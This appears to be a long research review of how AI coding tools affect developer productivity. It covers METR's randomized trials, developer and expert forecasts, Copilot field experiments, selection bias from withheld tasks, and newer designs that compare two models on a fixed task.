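Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can reach far more people, so they would be useful if answers like these were reliable. The trial makes it possible to check, because it combined a survey and a field experiment on the same people and the same quantity. In 2026, METR knew of no other study that had done this.

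### Forecasts and after-the-fact estimates in the 2025 trial

The two developer figures come from different questions. For the first, Becker and colleagues divided the developers' average forecast with AI by their average forecast without it. The second is an average of 16 answers to one exit survey question, with more weight given to developers who had completed more issues. Developers entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow and 1 if it had made no difference.

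The developers were fairly good at telling long issues from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for issues with AI and 0.59 for issues without it. But a correlation stays the same if every forecast is multiplied by the same number, so the developers could rank their issues by length and still be wrong about AI's overall effect on completion times. For example, if a developer forecasts 30, 60 and 120 minutes for three issues that take 45, 90 and 180, the correlation is 1 even though every forecast is a third too low.

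They also seem to have had some idea of which issues AI would help with most. METR's second trial offers a hint of the same skill. TFD (2026), a blogger who reanalyzed the trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This evidence is weak because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a bigger difference, and gave no confidence intervals.

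Weeks of work with AI moved the developers' average estimate of the speedup by only four percentage points. Each developer completed only about 15 issues, too few for them to detect a 19% slowdown from their own records. Their final estimates probably depended more on their initial beliefs and how the work felt than on any comparison of times.

The experts had no such experience to go on, but they did have a financial reason to be accurate. METR described the study, the repositories and the developers' experience with AI tools to them, then asked for the ratio of the average time without AI to the average time with it. It offered each expert

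$50 × (1 − (true ratio − predicted ratio)²)

or nothing if the result was negative. About a third of them could earn up to $100. The true ratio was 1/1.19, or 0.84. Under the $50 formula, someone who predicted 39% less time, a ratio of 1.64, would earn about $18, while someone who predicted no effect would earn almost $49.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that because the payment under this formula can't fall below zero, an expert doesn't always earn the most by reporting their true expectation. This flaw seems unlikely to have turned an expected slowdown into a forecast of 39% less time. A simpler explanation is that most earlier trials had found large speedups, and the experts assumed this one would too.

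### Errors in the other direction

People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Participants with the tool finished a small programming exercise in 56% less time than the control group, but estimated that it had raised their productivity by only 35%.

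The participants' error may be larger than it looks, because a 35% increase in productivity, read literally, means only 26% less time (1/1.35 = 0.74). But the confidence interval for the measured saving ran from 21% to 89%, which includes both 26% and 35%, so the participants might have been about right.

The control group, which had not used Copilot for the exercise and had only watched a one-minute demonstration video, also estimated a gain of 35% on average. Using the tool apparently didn't change people's average estimate of how much time it saves, but it did make them want it more. Peng and colleagues asked participants for the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about Copilot's release, and the average was $27.25 among those who had used it and $16.91 among those who hadn't.

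*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares the two experiments and attributes their different results to the tasks, since a short, self-contained exercise suits AI better than work in a large, old repository. This plausibly explains the measured effects, but the estimates barely differed between the experiments. In both, people reported a moderate speedup, while the measured effect was far worse than they estimated in one and apparently better in the other.

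Lobentanzer cites a similar mismatch in medicine, from a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft notes from their consultations. Although 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, the reductions they perceived were not associated overall with the changes in their recorded time. The tool did seem to help a little, since each increase of ten percentage points in its use was associated with about 30 seconds less documentation per scheduled hour.

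Across the wider research on programming, self-reports are more favorable than measurements. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies and sorted 167 productivity findings by direction. Of the findings based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. Of those based on objective measures, 55% were positive and 14% negative. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of finding often come from different studies and concern different outcomes.

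Part of the difference may come from how researchers word their questions. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking people whether they agree that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool." Someone who disagrees might mean that the tool had no effect or that it made them less productive, so a survey built from such statements can't clearly show harm.

### Effort and satisfaction

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) proposes that people confuse less effort with less time, so a person who says that AI saves time may be describing how hard the work felt. A task can take a long time with AI and still feel effortless. This explanation fits what one developer in METR's trial reported, but it is not the only possible one. How pleasant an experience is can also distort people's sense of time.

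Developers' satisfaction with a tool can also differ from how much time they think it saves. In a survey of 2,898 engineers reported in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, although around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving only 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 others were neutral or dissatisfied but reported saving over two hours a week.

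Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, found something similar among 99 experienced developers, recruited from AI-related projects to reach enthusiasts. On average, they rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6, and said they had to change the agents' code about half the time. Easier and more enjoyable work is a real benefit, but it can't be used to calculate hours saved.

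### Speed and value

Even an accurate answer about speed can mislead, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) explains this with three definitions of uplift, the increase in a person's output or speed from using AI.

Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still splits her day equally, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each.

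- Her old tasks would take 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, an uplift of 33%.
- Her new tasks would take 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, an uplift of 50%.
- The uplift in value depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth. If value is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the order is always the same:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

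The first figure is the lowest because it leaves out what she gains by shifting her time toward work that AI has made faster. The last is the highest because it counts all eight pull requests as if she would have written them without AI. The gaps widen as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three figures become 67%, 124% and 200%.

In an extreme case, a researcher might use AI to spend a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI made no difference to the rest of her work, it would speed up her current tasks by a factor of 3.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website hardly matters to her research. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks".

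The ordering depends on people knowing how much AI speeds up each task. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know this, and METR notes that mistaken beliefs could reverse the ordering in practice. An engineer who shifts her time toward tasks that AI only seems to speed up could produce less value than before.

### METR's 2026 survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It found them mainly through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong or unusual views about AI. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

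METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, while the median answer for speed was 3 times.

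A threefold increase in speed would cut the time per task by 67%, far more than the 18% METR estimated for returning developers in its second trial. But that trial probably missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. Since respondents were describing their current work, the speed figure is probably closest to uplift on new tasks, the most favorable to AI of the three measures. METR had expected a wider gap between speed and value.

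Asked in the same wording about each year, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The original trial was under way in March 2025, and its developers' forecasts implied a speed gain of about 32%, which METR considers consistent with the survey's figure of 1.3. Those forecasts were wrong, so the agreement suggests that beliefs about early-2025 tools were widely shared but doesn't show that they were accurate, although the survey covered different people doing different work.

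METR's own employees reported lower value gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier finding, or they may have overcorrected for it. AI might also help less with their work, or they might be less able to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly toward the view that they were more realistic, but nobody measured their output, so it's unclear whether their answers were more accurate.

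METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. Two had public work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and lacked enough information on another two. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as greater speed or volume than greater value.

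The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence of a large benefit because nobody had to pay, an AI model had estimated the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their work, so what a worker would pay for the tools could differ greatly from what the tools are worth to an employer.

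### What makes a survey answer informative

A useful question specifies what the respondent should compare. "How much faster are you with AI?" could refer to old tasks or new ones, and many people will probably think of their current work. Even careful definitions don't guarantee consistent answers. METR designed its question about the fraction of value to match its question about months of work, but the answers differed meaningfully.

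The scale should also let developers report that AI slowed them down. The exit survey in the 2025 trial did this by accepting numbers below 1, but developers still overestimated AI's effect. A better scale removes one source of bias but gives people no new information about how long their work would have taken without AI.

METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than the people using the tools. This is worth trying, but distance from the work does not by itself make estimates accurate. The economists and machine-learning experts were further from the work than the developers, and their forecasts were worse. A manager can see what a team produces but must still guess what it would have produced without AI.

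The trial results suggest that people may be better at comparing tasks than at judging the size of an effect. If so, surveys could be more useful for finding where AI helps most than for estimating the average gain. METR also sees promise in combining carefully chosen survey questions with studies of how people spend their time.

METR also suggests giving survey answers real consequences by asking what payment people would accept to lose their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them. It wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report that year. This comparison would test whether their beliefs are consistent, but
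finding out whether those beliefs are true would require measuring their work.

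## Randomized trials that found AI made developers faster

Most randomized trials before METR's had found that AI made developers faster. In 2022, Peng and colleagues had freelancers write a small program with or without GitHub Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) timed engineers at Google. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed trials of Copilot at three companies.

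| Trial | Participants | Work | Change with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | One assigned exercise | −56% time | −89% to −21% |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | One assigned task | −21% time | −40% to +3% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers | Their normal jobs | +26% pull requests per week | +6% to +46% |

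These trials tested older and simpler tools than the ones Becker and colleagues were testing when they measured a 19% slowdown, and none tested an agent, so better AI can't explain the better results. The trials also differed in the work people did and in how researchers measured it.

### Two trials with an assigned task

The freelancers in the 2022 experiment had to write a toy web server in JavaScript. It only had to read the text of a request and return the right text, such as the contents of a file or an error if the file didn't exist. It didn't need to handle real network traffic. Participants could see the twelve tests their code had to pass, and the clock stopped when the code first passed all of them.

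Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested lines or whole functions as the programmer typed. Participants who finished took an average of 71 minutes with it and 161 minutes without it. These averages leave out the 10 of 45 people with Copilot and 15 of 50 without it who never finished. The finishers in the two groups may not be comparable, even though participants were assigned at random. Still, if the people who didn't finish were mostly slow, leaving them out probably made Copilot look less helpful than it was, since more of them were in the control group.

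Erich Grunewald, commenting on Kokotajlo's *Linkpost* (2022), expected the result to be an upper bound on Copilot's benefits because the task was to write a web server, a common, clearly defined program with many examples online. Participants earned more for finishing sooner, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Paradis and colleagues wanted a task closer to a company's real work. They gave each engineer the same ten files of unfamiliar code, totaling 474 lines, and asked them to build a service that would record messages from a fictional product. The engineers had to search Google's codebase, write new code and update the tests. Half of them could use AI to autocomplete code, adapt pasted code to its new surroundings, and edit code according to written instructions. As in the freelancers' exercise, the task was complete when the code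 passed the tests.

The engineers took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without it, a reduction of 16%. The 21% in the table comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, like METR's, that also adjusts for differences between the engineers. One such difference favored the AI group, in which 44% normally spent at least five hours a day on development, compared with 28% of the control group. Engineers who did so finished about a third faster.

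With this adjustment, the interval includes zero. The unadjusted difference in log times was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the trial provides some evidence of a speedup but little information about its size. Paradis and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of bias because they evaluated their own company's tools.

### Copilot in ordinary work at three companies

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to Copilot before their colleagues got it. The developers kept doing their normal work, and the researchers counted their pull requests.

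Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails five months later raised the share to 42.5%. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues report that over the first 29 weeks, the developers offered Copilot made about 4% more pull requests than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To estimate the effect of using Copilot, the researchers in essence divided the effect of the offer by the increase in use that it caused:

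effect of use = effect of offer / increase in the share of developers using Copilot

The Microsoft figures for those weeks imply an average increase in use of about 18 percentage points, so the effect of use is 3.9% / 0.18, or about 22%. This method assumes that an invitation affects output only by getting people to use the tool. The 22% estimate applies only to developers whom the invitation persuaded, who may have had more to gain than those who ignored it.

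The main estimates cover a longer period and give more weight to weeks in which the groups' use of Copilot differed most.

| Company | Developers | Change in pull requests | 95% interval | Weight in combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% | |

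The evidence is less precise than the total of 4,867 developers suggests. The manufacturer supplied 62% of them, but its data have almost no influence on the result because all of its teams had access within about six weeks. The combined estimate comes mostly from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and employs two of the study's six authors.

It also leaves out an earlier trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was −39%, with an interval wide enough to include a gain of about 30%. The researchers excluded it because they lacked records of who had used Copilot. Including it under a cautious assumption about the missing records lowers the combined estimate to +21%.

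### How pull requests can increase without more work

Suppose a developer completes four jobs a week and submits each as one pull request. One job is to fix an error in how an online shop calculates postage, and she tidies up an old function in the same pull request. After she gets an AI tool, she starts submitting the tidying separately. She now makes five pull requests a week instead of four, an increase of 25%, but she does the same four jobs in the same number of hours, so her completion time hasn't changed.

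The count could also rise because she spends an extra afternoon coding instead of helping colleagues, in which case she produces more code but no faster than before. Or the AI could speed her up without raising the count, if she uses the saved time to put more into each pull request.

METR's fixed list of issues avoids this problem, as does giving everyone the same task. At the three companies, the amount of work in a pull request could vary. Cui and colleagues argue that an organization's habits keep the typical size of a pull request fairly stable. Randomization also helps, since a company-wide change in those habits would affect both groups. But Copilot itself may still have changed how developers divided up their work.

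The other data are inconclusive. Commits increased by only 14%, which would mean about 10% fewer commits in each pull request, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that pull requests got smaller. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, so the extra pull requests were probably not worse. At Accenture, developers compiled their code almost twice as often, but a smaller share of those attempts succeeded, which may mean they were doing more trial and error.

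### Why an assigned task may favor AI

Both timed trials differed from METR's in three ways. Their participants all started with unfamiliar code, so nobody could rely on years of knowledge of the project. Their instructions contained most of the information an AI tool needed, and the work ended when the tests passed.

In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) propose the simpler rule that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even slows people down, in mature codebases. They call this a conjecture that no study they reviewed was designed to test. The company trials are some evidence against it. Most developers at Microsoft maintain long-lived products, yet their pull requests increased by an estimated 27%. If that increase reflects a real gain, old code alone isn't enough to cause a slowdown, and the developer's familiarity with the code may matter more.

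The type of tool may also have mattered. An older autocomplete tool could help developers less than an agent does and still waste less of their time, because they can dismiss bad suggestions quickly.

### Whether less experienced developers gain more

Peng and colleagues concluded that Copilot helped less experienced programmers more. The estimate was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063), and it comes from an analysis of eight characteristics in only 70 people. At Google, senior engineers gained slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71).

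The evidence from Microsoft is stronger but still only suggestive. The offer of Copilot increased pull requests more among junior employees, recent hires and people who had previously made few pull requests. Part of this difference arose because 82% of newer employees eventually adopted the tool, compared with 72% of those who had been there longer. Among developers who used it, Cui and colleagues also report larger gains for those with less experience.

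Wittig and colleagues found five studies that suggest junior developers benefit more, and mixed results for senior developers. The five studies are weaker evidence than they may appear, since one is the freelancers' experiment and another is METR's trial, which recruited only experienced developers and so could not compare them with beginners.

These studies also define experience differently. The freelancers reported their years of programming, Google used job level, and Microsoft's records included time at the company. METR asked developers how familiar they were with each type of task. A programmer with 20 years of experience who joined a company last month is a veteran by years of programming but a beginner by time at the company. AI could plausibly help that programmer a lot with the unfamiliar codebase, even if it did little for an equally skilled colleague who wrote most of it.

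### Field experiments that found no change

Some randomized trials in ordinary workplaces found no clear effect. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, gave developers at a large software company their first access to Copilot for three weeks and told a control group not to use AI coding tools. They found no statistically significant change in pull requests, lines of code or time spent coding. Those who used Copilot still came to see AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable.

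This is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect. A quarter of the control group tried AI tools anyway, and a quarter of the other group never used Copilot. Many participants also did little coding in those weeks because of meetings, planning or vacations. The researchers suggest running such trials for six months to a year.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) describes the randomized field experiments as split between no significant change in merged pull requests and a significant increase. It cites the three-week trial and an early report on the Copilot experiments at Microsoft and Accenture as finding no significant change. The paper it cites for an increase, the later analysis by Cui and colleagues, covers those same Copilot experiments and adds the one at the manufacturer, so the findings conflict less than the split suggests.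 According to Lobentanzer, the early report had already estimated increases of 13 to 22% at Microsoft and 7 to 9% at Accenture, but too imprecisely to rule out chance.

These field experiments all tested Copilot before it had an agent, so they can't show whether agents increase output. A newer trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, ran in July and August 2026 at an Indian IT services company. Its design compares developers with no AI, with Copilot limited to Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku model, and with Copilot using Haiku and two stronger Claude models. Each participant works for seven hours on up to 14 features for an internal application, and hidden tests grade the code.

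This design can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of having AI at all, which METR's trial could not do. Since the company never published the application's source code, the models can't have seen it in training. But participants again worked on assigned tasks, and passing hidden tests is the same standard benchmarks use.

### Why the results are hard to combine

Wittig and colleagues judged it infeasible to pool studies of AI coding assistants into one more precise estimate, as medical researchers often do with small trials. The 45 studies they reviewed used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, but a typical study used only about five.

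Even measures with the same name can differ. Some studies timed tasks, while others asked participants to estimate the percentage change or rate how much they agreed that they had worked faster. Studies of code review might record the time until a colleague approves a pull request or the time until it is merged, which can be much later. Wittig and colleagues concluded that they could usually compare such results only by direction (faster or slower), not by size.

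The direction of a finding is also a crude summary, because it depends on how strictly the study tested its results. Among findings that only described a tendency, 81% were positive. Among those that were tested statistically, 54% were positive, 32% showed no effect and 13% were negative.

Studies also rarely examine the conditions that might explain why their results differ. Of the 27 papers that set out to measure productivity, 12 discussed no outside factor that could have influenced their productivity results. The other 15 discussed 44 factors between them, and 21 of those appeared only in METR's paper.

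The Google and Copilot results may agree less closely than they seem to. If every pull request contained the same amount of work and developers spent the same hours coding, 26% more pull requests would mean 21% less time on each one (1/1.26 = 0.79), which matches the estimate at Google. But the Copilot trials did not measure the work in each pull request or the hours spent coding, and both estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be far apart.

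## The follow-up trial of 2025-26 and newer trial designs

METR began its second trial in August 2025 to see how AI's effect on developers was changing as the tools improved. As in the first trial, developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. By February 2026, METR had concluded that this design no longer gave reliable results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimates and METR's reasons for distrusting them.

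### Participants and results

Ten developers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones. The 57 had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new developers' projects were more varied than those in the first trial, and some were smaller, newer and less mature. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of what it had paid before. By this time, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

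| Developers | Number | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, but the evidence that something changed between the trials is somewhat stronger. On the logarithmic scale METR uses, the returning developers' −18% is about 0.37 below the first trial's +19%. If these two estimates are independent and their intervals are 95% intervals, the gap has a standard error of about 0.16. It is therefore more than two standard errors wide, which would be unusual if AI's effect had stayed the same. But the +19% covers all 16 original developers, and the ten who returned may have been benefiting more from AI from the start.

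The estimated saving was smaller for the new developers, which is a little surprising. If large, old code contributed to the original slowdown, AI should help more on small, young projects. But the difference between the groups is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

People soon quoted the −18% without its confidence interval. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts claiming that the new research showed an 18% productivity boost. Those posts left out the 47 new developers and got the arithmetic wrong, because a developer whose tasks took 18% less time would complete about 22% more of them per hour (1/0.82 = 1.22).

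METR (2026) believes, mainly from conversations with participants, that AI had become more helpful by early 2026, but calls its own data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the increase.

### Developers and tasks missing from the trial

METR had more trouble than before recruiting and keeping developers. A growing share said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. One developer from the first trial was "torn" about returning because they wanted to help but also liked using AI. The trial therefore lacked many of the developers who expected the most from AI.

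In surveys, 30 to 50% of the participants who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, in case they were assigned to the no-AI group. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 5 hours each without AI and 4.8 hours with it, a change of −4%. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it, a change of −90%. Together, the ten tasks take 80 hours without AI and 42.4 hours with it, a change of −47%. If she withholds the two long tasks from the trial, it can only measure the −4% change, no matter how many developers like her take part.

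In general,

S_all = (1 − w) × S_submitted + w × S_withheld

where each S is a change in completion time and w is the share of her total no-AI hours that the withheld tasks would take. In the example, w is 40/80, or one half. The bias is much smaller if the withheld tasks are more ordinary. If the two tasks took 5 hours without AI and 4 with it, w would be 0.2 and the change for all ten tasks would be −7%. The trial's data can't show which example is closer to the truth, because they contain neither w nor S_withheld. The same formula applies to developers who declined to join.

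The estimates for withheld tasks also come from the developers, who were badly wrong about AI's effect in the first trial. If the 20-hour tasks really took 12 hours with AI instead of 2, the overall change would be −22%. That is still a larger saving than the trial would find, so overconfidence alone doesn't reverse the bias. The bias would reverse only if developers were wrong about *which* tasks AI helps with most, and there was some evidence in the first trial that they could tell. METR's judgment that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup is therefore reasonable, but a lower bound doesn't show how much larger the true speedup is.

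METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but it is concerned that the missing minority includes the most active users of AI, who may be the people of most interest. The 57 developers in the trial agreed to work without AI on about half their tasks, so Bowley overstates the problem in writing that developers are now so reliant on AI that they won't work without it.

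The lower pay makes it harder to tell why selection got worse. METR attributes most of the change to developers' rising expectations of AI, but acknowledges that $50 an hour probably compensated them less well than $150 had for giving up their AI tools. A third trial at $150 an hour might bring back some of the missing developers and tasks.

### Unfinished tasks and overlapping hours

If developers withhold a task before the coin flip, the comparison is still fair but covers a narrower set of tasks. Abandoning a task afterward is more damaging because it can make the two groups differ. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

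Suppose each group has three tasks that would take 2, 4 and 12 hours without AI, and AI saves a quarter of the time. The average is then 6 hours without AI and 4.5 with it. If the developer gives up on the 12-hour task in the no-AI group, that group's average falls to 3 hours, and AI appears to make work 50% slower. As in the first trial, adjusting for forecasts would correct most of this error only if she had known beforehand that the task was long.

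Agents have also made it harder to say how long a task takes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. Suppose a fix takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, works on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and checks the result for 15 minutes. If she records only the time she spent on the fix, it took 25 minutes, 50% less than by hand. If she records the time from start to finish, it took 65 minutes, 30% more.

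Neither figure is quite right, because the 65 minutes include useful work on another task and the 25 minutes leave out any time lost switching back and forth. If the other task is also in the trial and she records it the same way, the shared 40 minutes count twice. Comparing how much she finishes in a week with AI and in a week without it would avoid this problem, but METR's trial compared individual tasks.

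Participants mentioned two other differences between the groups. Some said the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had used AI. Others had started choosing tasks that suited agents, so the time saved on a task may be a poor measure of the value of doing it. METR thought these problems were less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

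### What the reanalysis adds

TFD used the data METR released to examine how much the effect varied. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample. This agrees with METR's estimates for the two groups, which also average about 6% when weighted by their precision.

TFD then fitted a model in which both usual speed and the effect of AI can vary by developer. The average speedup was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. With only about 14 tasks per person, some developers will look exceptional by luck, so models of this kind pull individual estimates toward the average. The result suggests that nobody who stayed in the trial was getting the tenfold gains some developers describe, at least not on the tasks they submitted.

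To gauge the selection problem roughly, TFD assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest speedups in the data. It starts from the average speedup of 6% and the maximum of 25%, then adds about 7 percentage points to each to account for the missing tasks. Those 7 points are the difference in speedup between tasks with large and small forecast savings. The average of the four figures (6, 13, 25 and 32) is 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports from the unrounded numbers.

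TFD uses assumptions chosen to favor a high speedup and does not present 20% as a best guess. One assumption, that half of all tasks are missing, goes further than METR's evidence, which is that up to half of the developers withheld *some* tasks. Still, 20% is not an upper limit, because the calculation can't include gains larger than those in the data, and developers withheld the kind of task that would go from 20 hours to 2 with AI.

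### When developers forget how to work without AI

When people and tasks are missing from a trial, AI looks less useful than it is. A control group can also cause a trial to overstate AI's usefulness, because people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Nate Rush raised this problem in defending the first trial.

*cyborg evals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that this has already happened to most software engineers. It gives the hypothetical example of a task that people could do without AI in 8 hours in 2024 but that now takes them 20. If the task takes 8 hours with AI, that is 60% less time than engineers now need without it, but the same time they needed without it in 2024.

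The right comparison depends on the question. A company that wants to know what would happen if its AI tools failed tomorrow needs the 20-hour figure. Someone asking how much more software the world produces because of AI needs the 8-hour figure, which a new control group can't supply once the skill is lost. The two biases may partly cancel out in a trial like METR's, but nobody has measured either well enough to know.

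### METR's alternatives and their costs

METR listed six ways to continue this research. The one closest to its original design is a shorter, more intense experiment, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse or hold back tasks. Raising the pay from $50 to $150 an hour would add $160,000 if 800 tasks took two hours each. Researchers would also learn less from a short experiment about how people's habits change over months of using a tool.

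Another option is to assign AI by developer instead of by task, so that each person uses it for everything or not at all. Developers then have no reason to hold back particular tasks. But METR expects even more people to refuse to take part, since half of them would lose AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because a fast developer would be in only one group, where her speed could look like an effect of AI. In the original design, she works in both groups, so her speed doesn't favor either.

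A standard formula shows the loss of precision. When researchers randomize whole people, the variance of the estimate increases by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

compared with the same number of unrelated tasks. Here m is the number of tasks per person, and ρ is the correlation between the times of two tasks by the same person, after any adjustment for forecasts. With 14 tasks each and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.3. The confidence interval would be about one and a half times as wide, or METR would need more than twice as many developers to keep it the same.

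Three of METR's alternatives need no control group. METR can collect observational data, such as public code changes and agent transcripts. Its *Notes*, which are informal research updates, include an analysis by Amy Deng of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's own technical staff. The stated aim of the analysis is to estimate an upper bound on the productivity gain. A transcript records what a person did with an agent, but not whether they would have done the same work without one or how long it would have taken.

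Questionnaires are cheap to run and can include people who refuse to join trials, but the developers in the first trial couldn't reliably say whether AI had made them faster. Tests of agents working alone don't depend on anyone's memory or cooperation, but they can't measure how much time an agent saves the person using it.

The last alternative is to give every participant the same task. This prevents participants from choosing tasks that suit them and lets researchers compare the quality of the results directly. But participants no longer do work they had already planned, and a single task may suit AI unusually well or badly.

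A larger set of assigned tasks would reduce that risk. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on randomized trials of this kind. The solutions they describe include standard libraries of tasks that different teams could reuse.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes using such a set to track AI's progress. Somebody would first estimate how long each task would have taken an engineer in 2022, for example 80 hours to write a basic JavaScript interpreter. Whenever a new model came out, engineers would do the tasks with it and record their times. The post estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each would cost around $10,000 per model, and possibly ten times that for experts in fields such as cybersecurity.

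This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it uses a guess about how long the task would have taken in 2022 in place of a control group. If the interpreter would have taken 40 hours in 2022 rather than 80, an engineer who now finishes it in 5 is 8 times as fast, not 16. The error matters less when comparing models, because an engineer who needed 10 hours with an older model is half as fast as one who needs 5 with a newer model, whatever the 2022 figure was.

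### The 2026 pilot comparing two models

In November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud that uses only this second kind of comparison. All participants used AI on the same task and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. A natural experiment, covered below with the observational studies, also examines Claude Fable 5.

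Participants had to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of data. Each participant had eight hours of active human time. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times, or 45% less time.

The speedup compares the time needed to reach a given result, not the quality of the final scripts. Suppose a script initially takes 60 minutes to run, and people using Opus 4.6 get it down to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. People using Fable 5 get it down to 20 minutes after 4.4 hours and have 3.6 hours left. They might use that time to reach 10 minutes, or they might reach only 19 because few improvements remain. The speedup is 1.8 in both cases. It could also differ if measured at another result, such as the run time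 the Opus 4.6 group reached after two hours, if one model is better at finding easy improvements and the other at finding hard ones.

Counting active human time avoids one of the problems in METR's second trial, because people don't have to decide how to record the minutes when an agent is working and they are not. It also means a model could look better by doing more of its work unattended, which benefits a researcher whose own time is scarce. Someone with a deadline, or who pays for the computers, would also want to know the total time and the cost of running the model.

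The result comes from people and models working together, so it doesn't show how much the people contributed. If Fable 5 could have reached the same level with a single instruction, the 1.8 would mostly reflect what the model can do alone. If people had to choose between its ideas and correct its mistakes, the 1.8 would be more a measure of how useful the model is as an assistant.

### What a comparison between models leaves out

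Using an older model as the control removes the main reason people had for refusing to take part. Some participants may be disappointed to get Opus 4.6, but they still have a capable agent. It also matters less if they are out of practice at working by hand, since neither group has to.

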